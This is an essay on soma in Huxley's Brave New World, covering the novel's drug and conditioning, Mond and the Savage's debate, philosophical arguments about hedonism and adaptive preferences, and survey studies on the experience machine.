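# Soma in Brave New World as a parable of pacified contentment

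## What soma does in the novel

*Brave New World* (1932) is a satirical novel by the English writer Aldous Huxley about a future society designed to keep its people content. It relies on conditioning, which shapes bodies, tastes and beliefs from before birth, and on soma, a drug handed out by the government that lifts mood, removes distress and leaves no hangover. Writers on ethics have long used the story as a warning about choosing the wrong goal, and writers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value) have since taken it up. A government or a machine could have a hedonic target, which is to make people feel as good as possible, or a preference-satisfaction target, which is to give people as much as possible of what they want. Huxley's citizens feel good most of the time and get nearly everything they want, yet most readers find their lives appalling.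 How far that reaction counts against either goal depends on the details of the book, which are stranger than its reputation suggests.

Huxley began the novel as a satirical reply to the utopias of H. G. Wells. It is set mostly in London in A.F. ("After Ford") 632, counted from the launch of Henry Ford's Model T in 1908. A single government, the World State, rules two billion people through ten Controllers, under the motto "Community, Identity, Stability". It grows its citizens in bottles and divides them into five castes. Alphas and Betas do the work that needs thought. Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons do the rest, and most of them come in batches of up to ninety-six identical twins. In a few fenced reservations, people still marry, bear children, grow old and worship gods.

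Four characters matter for the argument. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, is a former physicist who keeps the forbidden books in his safe. Lenina Crowne is a cheerful young worker in the London embryo store. Linda, a World State citizen, got lost on a holiday in the New Mexico reservation and was stranded there for about twenty years. Her son John, whom Londoners call the Savage, grew up there with a volume of Shakespeare and comes to London as a young man.

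### How the World State makes people content

The process starts while the embryos are still in bottles. Technicians starve Epsilon embryos of oxygen to stunt their brains. They move the embryos of future tropical workers through hot and cool tunnels, and expose them to hard X-rays in the cool ones, so that the children emerge with a horror of cold. The Director of the London hatchery tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

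In the nursery, nurses set eight-month-old Delta babies down in front of roses and bright picture books. The babies crawl towards them, squealing with pleasure. Then the head nurse sets off a siren and alarm bells, and after that sends an electric shock through the floor. Two hundred repetitions give the children a lifelong hatred of books and flowers. The state keeps Deltas away from books because they might read something that undid their training. One student doesn't understand the objection to flowers, and the Director explains that it is economic. About a century earlier, the state had taught the lower castes to love nature so that they would travel to the country and use transport. They did, but they bought nothing else. The state therefore replaced their love of nature with a love of country sports that need elaborate equipment. The babies' delight in the roses is genuine, and the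 state destroys it because it costs nothing. A government that aimed only at pleasure would have no reason to do this unless it thought the factories did more for happiness than the flowers, and the Director doesn't claim that.

Recorded voices then whisper to the children as they sleep. Beta children hear how glad they are to be Betas 120 times a session, three times a week, for thirty months. Other voices praise flying and new clothes, which the narrator describes as "adapting future demand to future industrial supply". Nearly every want in the World State is what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a want shaped to fit what is available.

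Waiting can hurt even when people want only what they can have, so the state also keeps the wait short. Mond tells the students that an impulse is like water under pressure in a pipe, which comes out of one hole as a violent jet but out of twenty as harmless little fountains. He says feeling builds up between a desire and its fulfilment. When he asks whether any of them has ever had to wait long for something, one boy says he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl and found the emotion horrible.

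Soma relieves whatever distress remains after conditioning. Nobody would need it if conditioning never failed and accidents never happened. The novel suggests this through Benito Hoover, a minor character with such a sunny temper that people think he could have done without the drug altogether.

### Doses, uses and costs

Chapter 3 briefly gives the drug's history. After a nine-year war and an economic collapse, the new rulers first tried force. They ordered everyone to consume a fixed amount each year, and when people refused en masse, they machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green and gassed two thousand lovers of culture at the British Museum. The Controllers eventually decided that force was no good. In A.F. 178 the state subsidised two thousand pharmacologists and biochemists, and six years later soma was in commercial production, thirty years before official sleep-teaching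 began in A.F. 214. The text describes the drug as "Euphoric, narcotic, pleasantly hallucinant". Half a gramme is enough for a half-holiday, a gramme for a weekend, two grammes for "a trip to the gorgeous East" and three for "a dark eternity on the moon".

Lower-caste workers collect four half-gramme tablets at the end of each working day and six on Saturdays. The upper castes carry their own supply and take it with coffee or in ice cream. Lenina takes half a gramme so that she can look rapt during an official's lecture without listening. After John leaves her at her door, she is unhappy and takes a gramme and a half, deciding against two because they might make her oversleep.

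Soma does not remove the desire behind the distress. When a friend advises Lenina to take soma and forget John, she replies that she does take it, but "in the intervals I still like him". Distracted at work by her longing, she cannot remember whether she has given one embryo its injection against sleeping sickness, and moves on to the next bottle. The narrator adds that a promising young administrator will die of the disease some twenty-two years later. This passage, which comes from the narrator rather than from Mond, supports Mond's view that strong feelings are dangerous.

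Linda's case shows what the drug does at high doses. Back in London, fat and prematurely aged, she wants nothing but soma and takes as much as twenty grammes a day, ten times a worker's weekday ration. Her doctor expects it to paralyse her breathing within a month or two. When John objects that soma is shortening her life, the doctor agrees "in one sense" but says that each soma-holiday gives her immeasurable stretches outside ordinary time. He would not allow it to anyone with serious work to do, but Linda has none. She dies at forty-four in a hospital ward full of music, scent and television. John shakes her in anger, and she half wakes, takes him for an intruder in her dream of an old lover, and chokes with terror in her eyes while he calls for help. He believes that he killed her. The scene leaves unclear how much the drug is to blame, but soma does not protect her from terror in her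 last minute.

A few moments later, in chapter 15, John comes upon 162 Delta hospital workers queuing for their soma ration. The official in charge gets them into line merely by threatening to stop the distribution. John tells them that soma is poison, announces that he will make them free "whether you want to or not", and throws the tablets out of the window. The Deltas attack him. Police in gas masks pump soma vapour into the air and play a recording called Synthetic Anti-Riot Speech Number Two (Medium Strength). Within two minutes the Deltas are weeping and kissing one another, and officials hand out a fresh supply. In this episode soma serves as wages, its withdrawal as a threat, and its vapour as a means of crowd control. Later, when an Alpha begs not to be exiled, Mond orders him dosed with the vapour without asking his consent.

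The state also requires a treatment that has the opposite effect to soma. Once a month it floods each citizen's body with adrenalin. Mond describes this treatment, the Violent Passion Surrogate, as the complete bodily equivalent of fear and rage. Lenina associates its onset with dreadful emptiness, breathlessness and nausea, but Mond defends it as a condition of perfect health. The treatment shows that the state does not keep people in constant bliss. The state may still aim to make people feel good over their lifetimes, since a government with that aim might well order such a treatment.

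### The argument between Mond and the Savage

After the riot the police bring John to Mond's study, where the two men argue through chapters 16 and 17. Mond argues that two thousand million people depend on machines, that the machines need steady people to tend them, and that strong feeling makes people unsteady. He says great tragedy requires social instability, pure science keeps producing discoveries that might force change, and religion consoles people for losses that no longer occur. The state has therefore given up all three for the sake of happiness. Its citizens have their wishes met, Mond says, and "never want what they can't get".

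Mond concedes that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the films with touch and smell that have replaced it, and he thinks there quite probably is a God. He says happiness always seems squalid beside the "over-compensations for misery" because it has none of the glamour of a struggle.

John asks why the state does not at least make everyone an Alpha. Mond replies that in A.F. 473 the Controllers cleared Cyprus and settled it with twenty-two thousand Alphas, gave them all the equipment they needed and left them to govern themselves. The Alphas worked the land badly, went on strike and schemed to escape the menial jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and when nineteen thousand had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. When asked about the lower castes' dull work, Mond says that they like it, and cites Ireland, where cutting the working day to four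 hours led to unrest and a large rise in soma consumption.

Mond is the only source for either experiment, and he is a ruler defending his own system. Even if his accounts are true, they support less than he wants. The Cyprus Alphas had been prepared for Alpha work before they left their bottles, so their war shows that people whom the state has made unfit for menial jobs will fight to avoid them. Mond also admits that the Inventions Office holds thousands of unused plans for saving labour, so the amount of menial work is at least partly a matter of policy. The Irish workers had presumably learned, like the Deltas in the nursery, to dislike books and the countryside, so it is not surprising that they had little use for three and a half more hours of leisure. Mond treats the extra soma they took as a sign that they were worse off, but by that standard the daily ration everywhere else is a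 sign of how much distress the conditioning leaves behind.

In chapter 17, John and Mond argue about value. John thinks a man who spends his life on easy pleasures has been punished, because the pleasures have degraded him. "Degrade him from what position?" Mond asks. He says the man is perfect as a happy, hard-working, goods-consuming citizen, and that calling him degraded requires a standard other than the World State's. Mond compares this to playing one game by the rules of another. John replies by quoting Hector in *Troilus and Cressida*, "value dwells not in particular will", meaning that a thing can be precious in itself as well as in the eyes of whoever prizes it.

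The rest of the debate depends on this exchange. If value depends only on what people want, and the state shapes what they want, then nobody inside the system has grounds to complain about it. But if some things have value whatever anyone wants, as John claims, a whole population can be satisfied and still be missing something. Mond's only answer is that this is "going rather far". He is badly placed to say more because he has already judged *Othello* better than the feelies, and he can't base that judgment on the preferences of citizens who could not understand the play. John quotes Shakespeare and appeals to God, but he does not prove his claim either.

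Mond then tells John that self-denial, courage and heroism are "symptoms of political inefficiency", needed only where things go wrong. He says soma supplies patience and good temper without years of moral training, and calls it "Christianity without tears". John answers that the tears are necessary and that "nothing costs enough here". He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond says John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John agrees. Mond adds the right to grow old and ugly, have syphilis and cancer, go hungry, catch typhoid and be tortured. After a long silence, John claims them all. Neither man asks whether poetry and typhoid have to come together, and critics have accused the novel as a whole of bundling separate evils in this way.

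### Stability as the aim

Happiness does not appear in the World State's motto. In chapter 3 Mond calls stability "the primal and the ultimate need" and presents all the conditioning as a consequence of that need. In chapter 16 he praises universal happiness for its usefulness, saying that it "keeps the wheels steadily turning" and that truth and beauty cannot. The state also acts as though stability matters more than happiness. It uses electric shocks to condition babies against a free pleasure for the sake of industry, and it rations soma according to whether a person has work to do.

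A short scene in chapter 12 gives the plainest evidence that Mond, who runs the system, is not confident in its official ethics. He has just read "A New Theory of Biology", a paper that treats the idea of purpose mathematically. He thinks it masterly but marks it "Not to be published". Its author will live under supervision and may have to move to a marine station on St Helena. Mond fears that such ideas could make the higher castes "lose their faith in happiness as the Sovereign Good" and believe that the point of life is some refinement of consciousness or enlargement of knowledge. He reflects that this is quite possibly true, but he protects the official ethics because the social order depends on it.

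Some evidence points the other way. Mond says that he gave up science to serve other people's happiness, and that he refuses labourers shorter hours for their own sakes. He may be sincere. The war that preceded the World State killed people with anthrax bombs, and a ruler who remembered it could value stability chiefly because misery follows when it fails. But he also cites stability as a reason for not shortening the working day, and he never puts order at risk in the book to make anyone happier. The World State is therefore not a pure example of either target. It gives people pleasure and satisfies wants it has chosen for them, to the extent that this keeps them quiet.

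### Huxley's later readings

John's own alternative is to retreat to a disused lighthouse, where he whips himself for his lapses into enjoyment and finally hangs himself. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that the book's most serious defect was that it offered John only two choices, an insane life in utopia or the life of a primitive in an Indian village. He said he would now add a third, a small cooperative community of exiles in which technology served people and the pursuit of humanity's ultimate purpose came before the greatest-happiness principle. He also described a really efficient dictatorship as one whose subjects love their servitude, and said it would need, among other things, a safer and more enjoyable substitute for alcohol and narcotics.

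*Brave New World Revisited* (Huxley, 1958), a book of essays on how far the world had moved towards his fable, gives soma its own chapter. Huxley wrote that the soma habit "was not a private vice; it was a political institution". He called the daily ration an insurance against personal maladjustment, social unrest and subversive ideas, and added that the drug made people more open to propaganda, as the riot scene suggests. He thought a dictator would not need to force such a drug on anyone and that making it available would probably be enough, since American doctors were already writing forty-eight million prescriptions a year for tranquillizers. Huxley also claimed that soma did no physiological or mental harm, which is hard to reconcile with Linda's death unless he meant only ordinary doses.

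In 1958 Huxley objected to using such drugs to rule people, and to calming them on occasions "when we ought to be tense". He did not object to mind-altering drugs as such, and wrote warmly of peyote and LSD. In his last novel, *Island* (1962), the people of Pala, an invented island with a good society, take a mushroom preparation that they call the moksha-medicine, after the Sanskrit word for liberation. They first take it in adolescence, as part of a ceremony, and afterwards only now and then, to see themselves and the world more clearly. A young prince who wants to modernise the island dismisses it as dope. At the end of the book, the troops of a neighbouring dictator take the island, with the prince on their side.

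## What philosophers argue from soma

Philosophers have tried to turn the common distaste for the World State into arguments about what makes a life good. Their usual target is hedonism, the theory that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The citizens of the World State feel good nearly all the time.
2. Their lives are not good for them.
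3. Therefore, feeling good is not enough to make a life good.

The words "for them" matter, because a life can be undignified or useless to others and still go well for the person living it. Chris Heathwood uses this distinction to defend hedonism against a related example, a man called Porky who spends a long and happy life having sex with pigs. Bramble (2016) reports in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that Heathwood thinks people notice Porky's lack of dignity, virtue or achievement and mistake it for a lack of well-being. A hedonist could say the same about readers who recoil from Lenina's life. But a parent who would not wish Lenina's life on a child is presumably thinking of the child's good, so this mistake can't be the whole explanation.

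Bramble is also a hedonist, but he thinks hedonists can agree that such lives go badly. He argues that bodily pleasures are easy to notice without being especially pleasant. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly and come while a person's attention is on something else, so people underrate them. He also argues that a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to a life as a whole, though it may refresh someone enough to reach a new pleasure. Bramble doesn't discuss the novel, but on his view a fiftieth soma trip to "the gorgeous East" would be worthless in itself if it felt just like the first. In *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?* (2003), the philosopher Russell Blackford finds a similar thought in John Stuart Mill, who wanted a life rich in both the number and the quality of its enjoyments.

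Bramble's final statement of his version of the theory treats pains the same way as pleasures, so it implies that a second migraine exactly like the first would not make a life any worse, which is hard to believe. It would also give no grounds for objecting to an improved soma that gave new and deeper pleasures every time.

### The experience machine and soma

The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which he described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and returned to in 1989. The machine gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back, while her body floats in a tank. She can program the rest of her life in advance, and once inside she forgets that she chose to enter. Other people can plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) reconstructs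 the argument as follows. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for her, but it would not be, so hedonism is false. Nozick does not prove that plugging in would be a mistake and relies on his readers to find it obvious.

Writers often treat soma as the same device in tablet form. *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, came with a letter warning against happiness from a drug that supplies the feelings without "the real loves, attachments, and achievements". That fairly describes Linda on twenty grammes a day, but it fits ordinary soma use less well. A worker who swallows half a gramme after his shift knows what he has taken and spends the evening in a real place with real people.

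The two users also want different things. Nozick's user has ordinary wants, such as writing a great poem, and in the tank she falsely believes she has written one. Her case counts against hedonism, but someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants can easily explain it, because she wanted the poem and got only the feeling. A World State citizen wants a game of electromagnetic golf and gets one. If something is wrong with his life, it is not a lack of pleasure or of satisfied wants. Soma and conditioning together are therefore a problem for both theories.

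Nozick held that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it, so he would not have accepted that his experience machine is bad only because it frustrates people's wants. Bramble supports him by pointing out that when a few people say they would happily plug in, others tend to think they are making a mistake, not that the machine would be best for them. The World State has set out to produce a whole population without the wants that the machine would frustrate.

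The British philosopher Roger Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, thinks that Nozick's experience machine has distracted everyone. He imagines a better machine, which creates a virtual world where many people make choices, form friendships and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro as difficult as the real mountain. This world offers most of what Nozick's user lacks. Crisp concludes that if hedonism is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves out goods other than pleasure, and that the difference between real and virtual may not matter at all. Readers' objections to the World State support his view, since its golf courses and parties are real but it has almost no love, art or free inquiry.

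Hedonists can also question where such reactions come from. Matthew Silverstein, as Bramble summarises him, argues that people come to want contact with reality because acting on that desire usually makes them happy, and that the desire then shapes their judgments about well-being. If he is right, a reader's horror at the World State could come from a desire that usually leads to happiness but would not do so there. Bramble replies that Silverstein has to explain how a desire becomes a judgment about what is good for people in general. Silverstein also has to say which judgments about well-being are not open to the same doubt, since the belief that pleasure is good must have a history too.

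### Meeting wants by changing them

A government that aims to satisfy preferences can succeed by changing what people want. This makes the target less safe than it may look beside a hedonic one, which a government could meet by simply cheering people up. Suppose a woman has ten wants and the state meets six of them, or 60%. If the state removes the four unmet wants, it meets all six that remain, or 100%. If it leaves those four alone and teaches her twenty new wants that it can easily satisfy, it meets 26 out of 30, or 87%. If it does both, it meets 26 out of 26. In each case, she still has only six of the ten things she originally wanted.

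The World State removes wants with electric shocks and adds them with sleep-teaching. The results are adaptive preferences, like those of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Losing a desire can make someone better off, as when a man stops longing for a woman who left him years ago. Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended giving up cravings. A defender of preference satisfaction therefore needs a rule that separates good changes in desire from bad ones. A rise in the share of desires satisfied cannot be the rule, since both kinds of change produce it.

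The British philosopher Derek Parfit examined whether adding easily satisfied desires improves a life in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, after which the person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, the dose gives no pleasure, and the supply will never run out. What Parfit calls a Summative theory adds up a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, and subtracts the unfulfilled ones. If the wish not to be an addict counts for 100 and each morning's desire for 10, the theory implies that from the eleventh morning onwards the injection has made the person's life better, which Parfit finds implausible. His drug is a cleaner test than soma because soma gives pleasure as well as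 satisfying a desire.

One repair would be to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, and that desire must count. He favours a Global theory, which counts only preferences about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On this theory, the injection makes life worse for the person in his example, who would rather not become an addict.

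This works for an adult who had a view of her life before she was injected. But the World State starts in childhood, and its sleep-teaching about the joys of being a Beta instills the kind of preference that a Global theory counts.

Another common reply is that only informed preferences matter, those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. But a Delta could learn what books contain and still shrink from them, because the shocks gave her an aversion rather than a false belief. An Epsilon could not understand the facts at all. Even people with good minds and full information may want strange things. Parfit recalls John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and adds that the man knows he could do important mathematics instead. A well-informed citizen of the World State might likewise still prefer golf to *Othello*.

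Appealing instead to the preferences people had before anyone interfered would not help a defender much, because the World State starts interfering while they are still in the bottle, before they have any preferences. The closest thing to an original want in the novel is the Delta babies' delight as they crawl towards the roses. That delight counts for something, but an eight-month-old's liking for bright petals is a poor guide to how she would want to live at thirty.

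That leaves the preferences she would have had with a different upbringing. But these would vary depending on the upbringing. Parfit suggests comparing how strongly a person would prefer each life if she were living it, but a state that controls conditioning can determine the result by making people love the life it chose for them more strongly. We can't decide which upbringing should set the standard without already having some idea of which lives are better, and preferences were supposed to provide that idea.

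Some philosophers conclude that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit calls this an Objective List theory. The goods he suggests include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty, and the evils include manipulation and the loss of liberty. John argues roughly this against Mond. Defenders of the theory can easily condemn the World State, but they have to explain how *Othello* could benefit someone who is only bored by it. Peter Railton, in a passage that Bramble quotes, calls it "intolerably alienated" to think that a person's good might fail to engage him at all, even if he were rational and aware. A hybrid theory avoids this difficulty by requiring that people both have worthwhile things and enjoy them. By that standard, the World State's citizens enjoy their lives but lack most of the worthwhile things, while John ends up without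 enjoyment.

### Kass, Bostrom and Pearce on engineered happiness

The American bioethicist Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, used the novel as a warning about biotechnology in general. In *Aldous Huxley Brave New World* (2000), he wrote that Huxley's dystopia "goes with, rather than against, the human grain". People want health, comfort, pleasure and long life, and Kass expected medicine and free markets to supply them until people had chosen the same debased condition as Huxley's characters, with no "need for World Controllers". He conceded that Prozac was not yet soma but found their similarity disquieting.

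Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) is a reply on behalf of transhumanists, who want people to be free to improve their bodies and minds with technology. Bostrom quotes another passage, in which Kass says that the final conquest of human nature will turn man into "a contented cow", and objects that the novel shows nothing of the kind. Its citizens have normal bodies and lifespans, but the state has deliberately stunted their minds and feelings. Bostrom calls them "subhuman rather than posthuman". The text supports his reading, since the hatchery starves Epsilon embryos of oxygen and nobody in the book uses technology to make people wiser or more capable than they are now.

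Bostrom's remedy is less convincing. He wants to protect people's freedom to choose enhancements for themselves and their children against any would-be controller, but Kass is worried about what free people would choose. Blackford meets that worry more directly. He argues that a society in which almost everyone is happy can still be repugnant if its people live emotionally flattened lives, without deep love, friendship or serious intellectual pleasure. He even accepts that a government could rightly legislate to prevent this. But then Kass needs evidence that cloning or mood drugs would flatten people's emotions, and a list of resemblances to the World State does not provide it. Huxley designed the World State to be as pleasant and trouble-free as possible, so any society that becomes more pleasant will resemble it in some respects. Lawler, writing in *The New Atlantis*, also worries about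 dependence on pills, but he doubts that anyone could produce Huxley's contented people, because technology meant to make people feel at home in the world has mostly had the opposite effect.

The British philosopher David Pearce goes further than Bostrom and wants to use biotechnology to abolish all suffering, but he regards soma as a bad model for this. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), he contrasts the "shallow, opiated contentment" of the novel with what he calls gradients of bliss. People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even their lowest moods would be pleasant. He points to the small minority of people who are already exceedingly happy by temperament without being manic. He says they respond normally to events and tend to be energetic, productive and creative. On his website, HedWeb, he adds that depression encourages submission, so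 people with better moods should be harder for a ruling elite to exploit.

In a separate essay on the novel, Pearce argues that the World State has not abolished suffering. Its citizens, including Lenina and Linda, take soma partly to escape unpleasant feelings. The novel is therefore weak evidence about what life without suffering would be like.

Pearce's proposal is harder to defend against the argument about shaped wants. He would prefer to set people's moods by altering their genes before birth, and their later gratitude would prove as little as that of the Betas. He answers that all sexual reproduction is already an experiment on someone who has not agreed to it. That is true, but parents who leave a child's temperament to chance do not choose the standard by which the child will later judge them.

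### What a reader is reacting to

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno thought Huxley had set up a false choice between happiness and depth or meaning. In "Aldous Huxley and Utopia", which he wrote for a seminar in Los Angeles in 1942 and later included in his essay collection *Prisms*, he complains that Huxley constructed the novel so that people can have only one or the other. The citizens are happy but shallow, John is deep but wretched, and no character is both deep and happy. According to the Italian study *"Mirabile mondo nuovo!" Adorno e Horkheimer lettori di Huxley*, Adorno and his colleague Max Horkheimer accepted much of Huxley's picture of a pacified consumer society, but they used it to criticize domination and refused to blame technology or progress as such.

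Elsewhere in *Prisms*, in an essay on the economist Thorstein Veblen, Adorno argues that every happiness promises both to fulfil a desire that society has formed and to bring something different from what society already offers. If so, a want's social origin isn't enough to discredit it, since all wants have a social origin. Pearce attacks the same forced choice in a passage headed *Philistine*, asking whether artistic genius really depends on inner torment.

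Adorno's complaint is part of a wider problem of method. The World State controls moods with drugs, shapes what people want, sorts them into castes, censors, and deliberately stunts minds. A reader's revulsion is a reaction to all of these together, so it can't be used as evidence against any one of them.

The Dutch medical ethicist Schermer (2007) argues in *Brave New World versus Island* that soma could not work without the pleasure industry around it and its users' lack of critical thought. Lenina is entirely herself when she takes soma, rather than betraying some truer self. The trouble is that the state has left her with hardly any capacity to examine her own values. Schermer calls mindless soma-taking a symptom of this condition, not its cause. She also notes that the islanders of Pala, Huxley's good society, take the moksha-medicine, condition their children, and assign jobs by physique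 and temperament. Neither conditioning nor a drug alone can explain why the World State repels people, unless Pala should repel them too.

One way to separate the causes would be to rewrite the story with one feature missing at a time.

| Feature removed | The new version | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Drugged moods | Conditioned citizens stay cheerful without soma, as Benito Hoover nearly does | Whether the drug adds anything to the objection |
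| Shaped wants | People with ordinary upbringings choose soma and the feelies | Whether pleasure is enough for people who could have wanted something else, as in Kass's prediction |
| Caste | Everyone has the same rank and the same start in life | Whether the objection is to injustice more than to contentment |
| Censorship | Shakespeare and new science are freely available, and hardly anyone bothers with them | Whether it is worse to be denied great things than to ignore them |
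| Stunted minds | Citizens have full intelligence and deep feelings, and are still content | Whether happiness and depth really conflict, as Adorno denies |

Even these five versions would not settle the matter. If caste and censorship are each enough to horrify a reader, removing only one will leave the reader horrified, so both will wrongly look harmless. One would also need versions that keep only a single feature, and covering every combination would take thirty-two stories.

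The version of the story that keeps only the drug is the most useful for judging soma. In it, educated adults live as equals in a free society where they can read any book, and some of them take a tablet on a Friday evening that cheers them up and leaves no hangover. This removes most of what is frightening in Huxley's novel. A reader could still object that people's moods should depend on how their lives are going, and that would be an objection to soma itself rather than to the society in the novel.

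## Whether people would choose artificial happiness

The case against soma rests on the judgment that people should not choose a life of artificial happiness. Most philosophers expect their readers to agree, but Kass fears that free people would choose such a life. Since 2010, several philosophers have tested whether people would choose it by asking them to respond to short stories about machines and pills. The share who choose the artificial life ranges from under 10% to 87%, depending on the story.

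### Starting inside the machine

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked students to imagine that a man comes to their door and tells them that scientists have plugged their brains into an experience machine by mistake, and that everything they remember came from a computer program. They can stay and forget the conversation, or return to real life.

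In one version, real life is in a maximum-security prison, and 87% of the students chose to stay in the machine. In another, real life is as a millionaire in Monaco, and 50% stayed. In a third, the students are told only that life outside is nothing like the life they have had so far, and 59% stayed.

The prison figure proves little, because even someone who cares about reality might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco figure is more informative, because if people valued contact with reality highly, a large majority of students should have chosen reality plus a fortune, but half turned it down. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. It would make people outside the machine refuse to plug in and people inside it refuse to unplug. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends this explanation and adds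 that aversion to risk may play a part.

The experiment has weaknesses. Only twenty-four students answered the prison version, and De Brigard gave no group Nozick's original story for comparison. In 2011, the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone they know, whereas Nozick lets other people plug in too. Smith's own experiments suggest that this difference makes the bias look larger than it is. Wanting to keep one's friends is not obviously irrational, even if they are simulated. In response, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, planned tests that set relationships against reality.

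### Choosing for Boris

Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, had earlier tried to write a story that favoured neither side. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine had not accepted the terms of the story. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down, although the story rules that out.

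Weijers then changed the story step by step. Removing distractions of this kind raised the share of people who chose the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of the reader added about 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half their life in the machine added another 12.

In the final version, the stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and everyone else. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine. In an earlier version, which said that decisions in the machine were truly autonomous rather than that they only felt autonomous, 60% chose it.

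Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experiences matter to well-being. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes a stronger argument by other hedonists, that these variants show no widespread intuition against hedonism.

Bramble says a bias in people's choices doesn't undermine Nozick's argument, because Nozick needed only the judgment that plugging in would not be best for someone, not a claim about what people would choose. This answers De Brigard, who asked students what they would choose, but not Weijers, who asked what was best for Boris and still got a small majority for the machine.

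Rowland (2017) gives a better answer in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, so a student could think that reality is good for him but that the extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's figures fit this view, since far more students stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy and long, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant.

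An article on the experience machine in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* dismisses this result because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland had anticipated this objection and seems to have answered it sufficiently. Only one of the seventy-three people wrote that the choice made no difference, and people who thought so should have split about evenly between the boxes.

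But in Rowland's version, Boris gives up nothing for reality, so even someone who was 95% sure of hedonism would pick reality in case hedonism is wrong. The survey shows that most people count reality in a life's favour, but not how much happiness they would give up for it. The answers from Weijers's students suggest that about half would give up reality for a much more enjoyable life.

### A pill instead of a machine

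The closest test of soma is Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven's 2018 paper *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study*, which compared the machine with less artificial and less disruptive options. Only 29% of people said they would plug into a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53% said they would take an "experience pill" that would make the rest of their lives "almost exclusively pleasurable". Users would have to take the pill every day for life, and it would do no long-term harm to their health.

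They also offered the machine as an escape from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences. Only 26% accepted, which is not significantly different from 29%. This is a problem for Rowland, because if people value reality but value pleasure more, many of those facing a miserable future should have plugged in, just as De Brigard's students stayed in the machine to avoid prison. The obvious difference is that De Brigard's students imagined they were already inside. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different wording, but it suggests that a person's starting point has its own effect, whether through bias or attachment to the life they have.

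When people were offered a pill instead of the machine, about a third fewer refused. A pill is more familiar than a tank, and its user still lives among real people and does real things. The encyclopedia article argues that the pill therefore makes people choose between pleasure and feelings that suit their situation, rather than between pleasure and reality. For example, a woman who took it would know that her brother had died and still feel wonderful.

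This makes the pill a poor test of Nozick's argument but a good test of soma, which at ordinary doses also leaves people in the real world. The survey comes close to the version of Huxley's story that keeps only the drug, and about half the respondents said they would accept the pill. This counts against the view that revulsion at chemical contentment is nearly universal. It also gives Kass's prediction some support, although people who say they would take a pill might not take it every day for decades.

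The pill still differs from soma in ways that could make soma either more or less acceptable. The pill lifts mood around the clock, whereas Huxley's citizens take soma only at intervals and still have bad hours. People who refuse permanent bliss might well accept that. But Linda's doses take her almost as far from the real world as the machine would, so the 29% who accepted the machine are a better guide to what people would think of her life than the 53% who accepted the pill. Hindriks and Douven also promised that their pill was safe, whereas soma is not safe at her doses.

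The largest difference is who controls the supply. Someone who says yes to the pill in order to feel good every day has not agreed to depend on an official for it.

Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which is closer to Pearce's gradients of bliss than to soma.

### What philosophers say they would do

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions, including whether they would enter the experience machine. Of the 1,642 who answered that question, 13% said yes or leaned that way, 77% said no, and about 10% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The share who said yes is close to the 16% among Weijers's first-year students.

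Bourget and Chalmers explain in *Editors' thoughts* that they asked "would you enter?" because Nozick had, and that perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational. They left the details of the experience machine to the reader, so a philosopher who answered no may have been thinking of her children rather than her own good.

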